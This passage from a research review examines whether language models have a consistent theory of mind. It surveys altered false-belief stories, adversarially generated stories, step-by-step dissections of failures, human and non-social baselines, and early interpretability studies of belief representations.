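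It is also unclear what the failures have in common. Ullman suggested that the errors about the cat on the box could reflect a failure of theory of mind, of scene understanding or of reasoning about spatial relations. GPT-3.5 might have been able to infer what people believe from what they see, but failed to work out that John would see the cat.

### New stories on the same principles

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on the same alterations for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They report results for seven stories with two questions each, and score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The two stories that depend on a character seeing an object as soon as he enters a room turned out to be very different from the other five.

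| Model | Ten questions on the other five stories | Four questions on the two stories about seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

Claude with reasoning got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions and zero on the other four, while Claude without reasoning averaged 0.5.

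In one of the stories that every model failed, Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower on the chest and leaves for school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto the suitcase and goes to a swimming class. Adu then comes back into the room, not knowing what happened there while he was away. The model has to complete one sentence about where Adu will look for the flower and another about where he thinks it is.

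The intended answer to both is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view on top of it. Claude's reasoning summary called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find the answer obvious because they picture the room, whereas a language model has to work out in many steps what Adu can see.

But the intended answer is disputable. In Ullman's version of this alteration, John looks around the room, a step that de Haan and colleagues left out. Their story ends as Adu walks in, so a reader has to decide whether the question is about the moment before or after he notices the flower. Before he notices it, he thinks it is on the chest. The phrase "look for" and the reminder that he doesn't know what happened both suggest that he hasn't found it yet. The other story that nearly every model got wrong, in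 which Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, has the same ambiguity.

De Haan and colleagues report no answers from people. If most people chose the chest, the four zeros would be weak evidence about the models. The next section covers how people do on altered stories like this one.

On the other ten questions, reasoning was clearly associated with better scores. De Haan and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of social reasoning. In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes a label for it that reads "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in.

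That reversal earned half a mark. The whole difference between the two versions of Claude is six half marks like this one, which are hard to interpret because a model could get 0.5 either for reasoning that came close to the right answer or for changing its answer when asked to explain it. The request for an explanation may also have signaled that something was wrong, since Claude's second answer began "You're right to question this!"

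Another reason for caution is that two questions about the same story are hardly independent, so the evidence amounts to seven stories, not fourteen separate cases. Claude with its reasoning switched off has also still been trained to reason, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge. As a better test, they propose letting a model without such training answer each question many times and counting how often at least one answer is right. If that model eventually solved everything the reasoning model solves, reasoning would have added only reliability.

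"Robustness" seems like the wrong word for some models, given older results that de Haan and colleagues reprint from another study. These results come from a collection of reworded stories like the one about Sally, in which some characters have false beliefs and others have true ones.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
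| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

When o3-mini, a small and now old OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones. Its average stayed the same and would have hidden the problem, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately. The model seems to have treated more and more characters as mistaken, whether they were or not, which is the error GPT-3.5 made when Sam could see through the bag. Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The larger o1, also old now, improved on true beliefs with more effort, though it still got about half of them wrong.

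### Stories selected because a model fails them

Researchers who alter stories by hand can test only the changes they think of. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for stories that a particular model gets wrong. Its program, ExploreToM, builds stories from simple actions in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects, tell each other things in private or in public, spy on each other and get distracted. After each action, the program updates a record of what each character knows, which it uses to generate questions with reliable answers. People who checked 100 of the answers agreed with 99.

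The program extends a story three actions at a time and gives priority to the unfinished stories with the lowest value of

f = (share of questions the model answers correctly) + 0.1 × (1 − share of random continuations that meet the requirements).

The researcher sets the requirements, which include the number of people and rooms. The first term steers the search towards stories that the model misunderstands, and the second steers it towards stories that can still meet those requirements.

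People usually quote the scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Each is the model's lowest score across 18 sets of stories, which differed in the actions they allowed. On its easiest set, GPT-4o scored 77% and Llama 75%. GPT-4o also got 61% right on a random sample of belief questions about the stories selected to be hard for it. The 9% is the lowest result from a search for stories that models get wrong, so it shows that such stories exist, but not that a user would often run into one.

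Newer scores on similar stories are higher, though none come from a search aimed at the model being tested. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, gave several models 1,066 ExploreToM questions. GPT-4o got 67% right, which is less impressive given that a model with only half a billion parameters got 61%. They also noticed that the yes-or-no questions were heavily biased, so a model could presumably score well by favouring one answer.

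Slater and colleagues also used a version of ExploreToM to build the false-belief stories on which four models from 2025 scored between 77% and 84%. They mention two possible reasons why these scores are so much higher than the early ones: the models were newer, and nobody had searched for difficult stories. No one seems to have published results from searching for stories that are difficult for a 2026 model, so we can't tell how much each reason contributes.

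Results from other difficult tests suggest that models have made real progress but still make many errors. FANToM tests models on conversations that people join and leave, and its strictest measure gives credit only if a model answers every kind of question about a scenario correctly. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports scores above 60 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whereas the best score in 2023 was 12.3. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests beliefs about other people's beliefs with 1,800 questions. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both got about 59% right with step-by-step reasoning in their answers but no extended thinking.

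ExploreToM's results also suggest that models may fail because they lose track of events. About half of its questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, because everyone in the story knows the same thing. Answering them requires only keeping track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of these questions right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' answers would differ. Llama and a third model, Mixtral, also did worse on the first group. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a skill needed for reasoning about beliefs. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may contain different proportions of yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess.

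When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from the simplest actions, at least 78% of them gave all the characters the same beliefs. A model's average score on such stories would mostly measure whether it can follow the plot.

### One failure taken apart

Researchers can find out which step fails by spelling out one inference at a time and checking whether the answer improves. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) did this for the transparent container in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it. Pi and colleagues used 14 such stories and asked about each version 20 times.

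| What they changed or added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

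Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but both models still chose the wrong food more than half the time. GPT-4 reached 90% accuracy only when the story added that she recognises the contents. Pi and colleagues infer that GPT-4 was failing to work out that if Anna looks at a transparent container, she knows what is in it. They also argue that it can't have been relying purely on familiar wording, because their repaired stories are no closer to the classic task than Ullman's are.

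This is good evidence that GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge once the story included it. It is weaker evidence about which inference was missing, because the successful addition nearly states the answer. The two control versions don't fully solve this problem. Recognising what the label says directs attention to the jam, so it is not a neutral comparison. Visualising what is inside directs attention to the ice cream, and by itself produced about half the improvement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from mentioning the contents again near the end of the story.

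Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite a later version of this study as evidence that many of the errors come from limited models of the physical world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. They point out that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. But adding physical facts to the story, that the container is see-through and that anyone can see inside, had no effect. The additions that helped were about Anna looking and what she learns from it.

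Whether that counts as understanding the scene or understanding minds is partly a matter of definition. Pi and colleagues regard the inference from looking to recognising as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. This seems right, because someone who understood that beliefs guide action, but not that people get their beliefs by looking at things, would have an incomplete theory of mind.

### Giving the model a record of events

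Stories with many events pose a different problem, because one early mistake can make all the later conclusions wrong. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate such mistakes from errors about beliefs. Their system, PDDL-MIND, is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, which computer scientists use to describe actions and their effects.

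The researchers wrote rules for seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can happen and effects that follow. A language model translates the start of the story into a list of facts and the rest into a sequence of these actions. An ordinary program runs through the sequence, discarding any action whose conditions aren't met and updating the facts after each remaining action. The language model then answers the question using the resulting record.

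Yi and colleagues compared the full system with a version without the checking, in which the model got the list of actions but had to track their effects itself. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on two tests, one about a single person acting in a home and one about several people who act and talk.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA (one person) | MuMa-ToM (several people) |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
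| Its own list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of actions. GPT-4o wrote that list itself, so it could evidently extract the events when the researchers made this a separate task with a fixed vocabulary, but it didn't do so reliably while also trying to answer a question about someone's mental state. The checked record added another 9 to 11 points.

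Yi and colleagues then examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand, 20 from each test. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete, but they didn't try to determine whether the model had misread a sentence or lost track of events. In the other 27, the record was correct and the model still reasoned badly. Since about 12% of answers were wrong, reasoning errors would account for roughly 8% of all answers. With only 40 cases, this is a loose estimate, and reasoning errors could plausibly make up anywhere from half to four-fifths of the wrong answers.

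The two kinds of error are recording the story wrongly and drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In one story, David opens and closes a kitchen cabinet. The model recorded the cabinet as a place instead of an object, and the program rejected the action of opening it, so the record didn't show that David had seen any cabinet. In another, Karen opens the microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. The model recorded this correctly but concluded that Karen was looking for chips. It failed at the reasoning that the naïve utility calculus describes, since someone who wanted chips would have taken them when they were within reach.

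Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail complex theory-of-mind tests mainly because they parse and track the story unreliably, and less because of limits in reasoning about beliefs. Their breakdown supports this with the qualification that the record helped mainly with working out what people want. On the test about one person, GPT-4o's score rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about goals, but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and gained nothing on beliefs, where it already had 93.3%. The larger gain on goals makes sense because a person's goal often shows in what they saw and passed over, which is easy to lose track of in a long story.

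The record may already contain some of the reasoning about minds. It includes what each person has seen and heard, as well as the positions of objects. The rules include principles about how minds get information. People who are present when somebody speaks hear what is said, and people see an object under certain conditions. A question about who knows a secret from a conversation becomes nearly trivial once the record lists everyone who heard it. This may explain much of GPT-4o's improvement on FANToM, from 45.3% to 78.5%. If these principles belong to a theory of mind, the researchers put part of that theory into the rules, which left the model less to infer.

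Checking also can't correct rules that don't fit the story. If the rules let people see into a closed container only after opening it, the record would wrongly show that Sam hasn't seen the popcorn in her transparent bag, even though every step passed the check.

*OmniToM* (2026) divides the task differently. It asks models first to list the beliefs in a story, then to classify beliefs by features such as whether they are true. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on listing, where both missing and superfluous beliefs lowered the score, and 86% on classification. The results on the project page fit the idea that models have more trouble extracting the relevant facts than reasoning about them. But GPT-5 judged whether the listed beliefs matched the reference list, and a reasonable reader might also have listed different ones.

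### Telling a misread scene from a missing theory

These studies suggest a way to trace a single wrong answer to its source. Researchers could add a sentence to the flower story saying that Adu looks around the room, and then ask four questions.

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Where is the flower when Adu comes back? | The model lost track of events |
| Would a camera that switches on as he enters show the flower on the suitcase? | It misread the physical scene |
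| Has Adu seen the flower on the suitcase? | It didn't connect looking with knowing |
| Where does Adu think the flower is? | It didn't connect what he has seen with what he believes |

The camera question is useful because it requires the same understanding of the room as the questions about Adu, but no reasoning about anyone's mind. If a model answers it correctly and then says that Adu hasn't seen the flower, misunderstanding the room doesn't explain the error. A model that gets the camera question wrong may have a good theory of mind but fail to work out what is visible from the door.

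Each question should go into a separate conversation, because earlier answers act as reminders, as they did in the story about the mouldy chips. For the same reason, a model could answer all four questions correctly and still fail the original one. In that case it can do each step of the reasoning but doesn't combine the steps unless somebody asks for them one by one. GPT-4o's results with PDDL-MIND look like an example of this, as does Claude's second thought about the shoe box.

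The distinction matters for the claim that a model lacks a theory of mind. In Chandra and colleagues' terms, a model that misreads the scene may be applying a sound general theory, θ, to a faulty picture of the situation, μ. Many of the failures on altered stories are compatible with this, so the early claim that they rule out a theory of mind was too strong. But missing a fact about transparency or eyesight does not explain why GPT-3.5 expected Mark to be wrong about a cat he had moved himself, or why o3-mini treated more people as mistaken the longer it reasoned. Cue matching explains those failures better.

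The distinction is less comforting for someone who wants to use a model. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write to a colleague, Priya, about a project. An email changed the deadline after Priya had dropped off the thread. If the assistant doesn't notice that she had dropped off, it will write as though she knew about the new deadline, even if it understands how beliefs work. If a model reads situations correctly 90% of the time, and then reasons correctly 95% of the time, it will be right in about 86% of cases. Perfect reasoning about beliefs would raise this only to 90%.

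The remedies that worked in these studies are also hard to apply outside them. Pi and colleagues knew which inference to spell out because they knew the answer. Yi and colleagues could write seven actions in advance because the stories in their tests consist of a few types of event. When GPT-4o had to devise the rules itself, its score on the test about one person fell from 88.3% to 74.9%. In real situations, the effect of an action such as hiding something depends on how badly a person wants to avoid discovery, and some reactions depend on professional or cultural norms. What a person can see, hear or be expected to know also differs between a kitchen, a hospital and an email thread. A model with one general theory of minds could still give mismatched answers to equivalent stories if it interprets some of those settings more accurately than others.

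## Are people, and models on non-social problems, any more consistent?

People also read some situations better than others, and we don't usually conclude that they lack a theory of mind. Inconsistent answers are evidence that a model lacks one only if reasoners who have a theory of mind answer more consistently. The inconsistency also has to be specific to reasoning about minds. If a model contradicts itself just as often about logic or counting, its errors about Jason may only reflect general unreliability. We therefore need to compare its results with those of people on social problems and of models on non-social ones.

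### The same rule with different content

The best-known evidence that people's reasoning depends on content comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they have to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and typically about one in ten gets it right.

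In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards now stood for four drinkers: one with a beer, one with a Coke, one aged 22 and one aged 16. Nearly three-quarters of the participants correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call this difference a content effect, because the two rules have the same logical form.

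The two versions may not pose the same problem, since people have to test whether the card rule is true but look for people breaking the drinking rule, which is a law. Psychologists disagree about whether people do better on the drinking version because of this difference, because the situation is familiar, or because they have a special talent for spotting cheats. Still, people who reason well about the bar often fail with the cards, even though both versions only require them to understand an "if … then" rule.

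Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found content effects in everyday reasoning too. They wrote 433 short prompts about objects and directions, each with a blank and two possible completions, and analysed answers from 142 people and 46 language models. In one prompt, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

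People answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing one word could make a large difference. 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew.

People's predictions also disagreed with their inferences. They often failed to predict that soup on the table would get colder. But when told that the soup had gotten colder and asked where it had been, they usually chose the table. Researchers have treated this kind of disagreement as a sign that a language model has no single causal model of the situation.

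Many models had trouble with the same prompts as people. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, fitted the human data best. Its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at .89 across 22 types of prompt, though it was right only 61% of the time. Stronger models made fewer of the errors people made. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek R1 scored 90%.

The stew result may not be a failure of reasoning. People heat stew on a stove, so a reader can reasonably assume that Ali turned it on for the stew and is about to move the pot. Few people heat a cup of coffee that way. A score below 1% is far below chance, so almost everyone settled on the same interpretation. If they did so by working out what Ali wanted, theory of mind led them to the "wrong" answer. A model's answers to the fruit and film stories could differ for similar reasons.

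Studdiford and Lupyan also tested 70 more people and repeated questions they had got wrong. Accuracy on the first and second attempts correlated at .60, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention, but the answers weren't fully stable either. If people's answers to the fruit and film stories were only this repeatable, GPT-4o's correlation of .48 for predicting actions wouldn't be far below the best we could expect from people. This comparison is rough because the .60 comes from questions about physical events.

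### Adults and false beliefs

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom's 2007 false-belief task for adults offers a more direct comparison. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants divide 100% among the containers according to how likely Vicki is to look in each first. Some learn that the violin is now in the red container, and others learn only that it has moved.

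Vicki's belief is the same in both conditions while the reader's own knowledge changes, so this is an invariance test. If knowing where the violin is makes people think Vicki is more likely to look there, they show what psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the task to OpenAI models in a study in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The table shows the average chance given to the blue container, where Vicki believes the violin is.

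| Who answered | Not knowing where the violin is | Knowing it is in the red container |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2007 | 71% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | about 77% |

The human figures are average ratings, not the share of people who chose blue. Someone who thinks Vicki will probably go to the blue container, but might go to where that container used to stand, could sensibly write 70%. A rating below 100% is therefore neither a mistake nor a sign of inconsistency, but the 12-point difference between the columns does show inconsistency.

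Even that difference is probably an overestimate. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014). They measured the effect by the ratings of the red container, which had risen from 23% to 34% in the original study. Their combined estimate was less than half the original effect. In their largest experiment, the ratings rose from 16.5% to 22.1%. In the pooled data, knowing the violin's location made no statistically significant difference to the ratings of the blue container.

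Adults are fairly consistent on this task. GPT-4o was much less consistent, and its answers moved in the opposite direction from theirs. GPT-5 was more consistent than adults, since its answer didn't change.

GPT-5 was worse at predicting people's answers. Yongsatianchot asked it to estimate the average human answer, and it gave the blue container 80–85%. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container. Yongsatianchot notes that those studies typically use only two containers. GPT-5 also seems to have treated the share of people who choose a container as an average rating.

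People do worse on altered false-belief stories like those Ullman used to test GPT-3.5. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that adults were almost perfect on standard stories. But a separate group of 757 people failed half of the alterations, which included making containers transparent. The GPT models of the time also did poorly.

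Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people stuck to the familiar script or overlooked a physical fact, such as that the contents of a transparent box are visible. Either way, Ullman's argument needs an extra step, which is to show that people get the particular altered story right. Otherwise, a model's failure on that story isn't evidence that the model lacks something people have.

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new versions of several standard tests, with the same logic but different content. People scored higher on the new stories than on the originals in a test of hints and in a test of faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4's scores didn't differ significantly on either test. People's higher scores show how hard it is to write new social stories that people find equivalent to the old ones. They don't show that people's reasoning was less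 abstract than GPT-4's, because the new stories may simply have been easier.

### Competence and performance

One defence of people is that they are able to work out the right answer (competence) but sometimes fail to do so on a particular occasion (performance), perhaps because they are tired, rushed or misled by the question. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* takes this view of the violin task, arguing that adults certainly understand false beliefs but find it harder to predict Vicki's behaviour when they know where the violin is.

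Research on children supports the distinction. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reviews studies in which young children did better on false-belief tasks when researchers made the tasks clearer or less demanding. In one, children did better when asked where the character would look *first*. This small change can't have taught them what beliefs are, so some of them must have understood more than their earlier answers suggested.

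Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that momentary lapses explain people's errors in their study. Lapses should be sporadic, whereas these errors recurred, and the models' answers predicted them. But an error can be systematic without showing a lack of competence. In a visual illusion, many people still see one of two equal lines as longer after measuring both. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can step back and recognise their mistakes.

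If this defence applies to people, it also applies to models. But without conditions it would excuse every failure, so anyone who uses it should be able to name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and show that the errors disappear.

GPT-4's poor score on faux pas meets these conditions. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that they are new. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't provide enough information. They suspected that the model was too cautious to commit to an answer, so they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question of this kind correctly. Because the new wording doesn't favour either answer, this is good evidence that the model could already make the inference.

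Other cases are weaker. In Pi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 handled the transparent container correctly only when an added sentence nearly gave away the answer. There is also no obvious obstacle that would explain why GPT-3.5 expected Mark to be wrong about where the cat was when he had just moved it himself. Forgetting isn't a plausible explanation, because the model has the whole story available when it answers.

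The defence will also remain stronger for people, because there is much other evidence that they understand beliefs. They lie, keep secrets and explain misunderstandings in situations that nobody designed as a test. Their answers on false-belief tasks don't seem to come only from patterns in language. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) used the predictions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a measure of such patterns. The answers of both people and GPT-3 depended on whether a character had seen an object move, but GPT-3's predictions didn't fully explain the effect in people.

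### Models on problems without minds

Logic problems are a good comparison, because researchers can change their wording or content and prove that the answer stays the same. In *LGMT* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues gave six models pairs of equivalent problems. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown.

To create a pair, a program applies one of 20 logical rules to a formal version of the problem, and a language model translates the result into English. For example, the premise that all social media applications have chat or video features becomes the premise that every application either isn't a social media application or has chat or video features.

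The models gave different answers to the two versions in 20.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of 3,091 pairs. GPT-5.2 did so in 26.8% of pairs. It went from a right answer to a wrong one in 16.5% of all pairs. In the other 10.3%, its first answer was wrong and it changed to the right answer or a different wrong one.

The rate depended on what the researchers changed:

| Change | Average share of pairs with different answers |
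|---|---|
| Reordering, repeating, combining or adding premises | 16% |
| Rewriting a statement in an equivalent logical form | 25% |
| Renaming the things and properties in the problem | 33% |
| Rewriting the conclusion | 34% |

Of these, renaming is the most like moving Jason from the fruit room to the festival, because it changes the content and keeps the structure. But it can replace meaningful words with letters, turning a problem about applications into one about objects with properties P, Q and R. That is more like moving from the bar to Wason's cards, and people would probably do worse too.

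Few of the disagreements seem to come from bad translations. Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of them and found only five caused by a faulty rewrite or a misread answer. However, GPT-5.4 did the initial screening and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so it may have missed some. Some disagreements may also be due to chance, particularly for the two reasoning models, whose settings the researchers couldn't fix to reduce random variation.

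*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses much easier problems. In a typical one, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the question is whether the ground is wet. The test has 350 such problems, each with four reformulations. One of the four reverses the right answer, so the test measures whether a model changes its answer when it should, as well as whether it keeps the same answer when only the wording changes.

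The models answered 93–99% of the original questions correctly. The share of problems they got right in all five versions ranged from 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 96.9% for o4-mini. Part of this drop would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that was right 97% of the time would then get all five versions right only 86% of the time.

But the errors depended on how the question was reworded. Putting it in the passive voice caused little trouble. GPT-5.4-mini had the most difficulty with the contrapositive, in which "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It got both the original and this version right in only 72% of cases. Most people miss the same logical step in Wason's task, where they need it to see that they must turn over the 7.

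More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, which then got all five versions right on 85.4% of problems. It made no overall difference to GPT-5.4, which improved on other problems but did much worse on those involving "all" and "some". On those, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and was wrong each time. This looks like the excessive caution GPT-4 showed about Lisa and the curtains. If so, a fault that seemed to be about understanding minds can also occur on problems that don't involve them.

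These logic tests leave out the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Most of its 544 questions involve tasks such as counting, reading pictures and following simple rules. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

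The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, the average score fell to 86%. Randomly spread errors would have lowered it to about 60%, so the errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

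Only the half that a model always got wrong can show that its reasoning depends on surface content. The other half is random variation, which studies comparing equivalent social stories have mostly not measured.

The test probably makes models look worse than they would in everyday use, since it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Vision errors also lowered scores, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. On groups of questions without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. In 8% of wrong answers, a model responded to the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key detail had changed. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake with the transparent bag of popcorn, so cue matching isn't confined to social problems.

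People were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group. This doesn't show that they are less reliable than the best models, because the people worked without calculators or other aids, and the researchers had dropped questions that people found hard. The score also doesn't measure how consistent people are, because they saw only one question from each group and answered it once.

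### What the baselines change

These results weaken the argument that inconsistent answers across equivalent stories show a model has no theory of mind. People's answers also change with content, and models contradict themselves about logic too. People might well fall short of the near-perfect correlations that Muchovej and colleagues expected.

If a model's logical reasoning depends on what the objects are called, its social reasoning may depend on surface content for the same reason. In that case, its social reasoning isn't abstract, and a user has just as much reason to worry about unfamiliar situations. The non-social results undermine only the narrower claim that the model is missing something specific to reasoning about minds.

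We also can't subtract the failure rate on logic problems from the rate on social stories to find out how much of the failure is specific to social reasoning. The logic problems differ from the stories in difficulty, length and number of possible answers, and were mostly tested on different models.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have tested people and current models on the same set of equivalent social stories and on non-social problems with matching structure. Such an experiment could start with the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires from the fruit and film stories, after fixing the differences in wording and in how the mixed options work. Each person and model would answer every problem in both settings, and again later, which comes to 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 short questions per person.

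The non-social version could involve a warehouse program that sends each order to one of two depots. It checks a stock list, which may be out of date, and chooses the nearer depot unless the list shows the item only at the farther one. The list corresponds to Jason's beliefs, the order to his desires and the distance to his effort. The counterpart to the festival could be a program that assigns printing jobs to either a machine that is free in 5 minutes or one that is free in 90.

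The non-social problems would have to state the program's rule, whereas readers work out for themselves how Jason chooses. Stating the rule would make those problems easier, so the experiment would also need a social version that states Jason's rule.

The main result would be how well answers match between settings, compared with how well they match when the same person or model repeats a problem. If a model's answers matched as well as people's between the two programs, but much less well between Jason's two choices, that would be good evidence of a weakness specific to reasoning about minds, provided that stating Jason's rule removed the gap. If the model did worse than people on both kinds of problem, it would more likely have a general difficulty applying the same reasoning to new content. If people's own answers about the fruit and the films matched poorly, even after allowing for chance,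 the two stories would be a bad test of theory of mind for both people and models.

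## What do the internal workings of models show?

Matching answers about the fruit room and the film festival could come from one causal model of minds, from two narrow rules that happen to agree, or from a general procedure that works just as well for things without minds. To find out which, researchers can examine the calculations inside a language model if its developer has released the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so the studies below use open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The results may not hold for today's best models.

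### Reading and changing activations

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers update in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, at the end of a question about where Sally will look, a head may bring in information from the word "basket" earlier in the story. The model then turns the last token's activations into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. If one token's logit is one point higher than another's, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

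The simplest way to study activations is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them, such as whether a character's belief is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that probes could recover what different characters believed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly reports that some attention heads in a model that processes video separated the main character's belief from the view of an all-seeing observer.

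However, a model may not use all the information that a probe can detect. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the activations at a colour word could distinguish perfectly between Anna's belief and the truth. But when the researchers altered the part of those activations that controlled the model's answer, answers about Anna and about reality changed almost equally. That part evidently held the colour but not whether it was Anna's belief or the truth.

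To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If this changes the second answer as they predicted, the component probably carries the information they are testing for. In steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activations, usually the average difference between two kinds of prompt. They can also disable a component by setting its activations to zero.

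### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

Sahin and colleagues used patching and steering to study how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, solves false-belief tasks. They compared beliefs with photographs and Python lists, using prompts like these:

| | Outdated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck before she drives away. |
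| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. | The photographer takes the picture after Bob moves it. |
| Python | List b is a copy of list a. One element of a then changes. | b is a second name for a. One element of a then changes. |

The model has to say where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what a certain element of b is. Two other sets of stories involve dyed hair and a library book.

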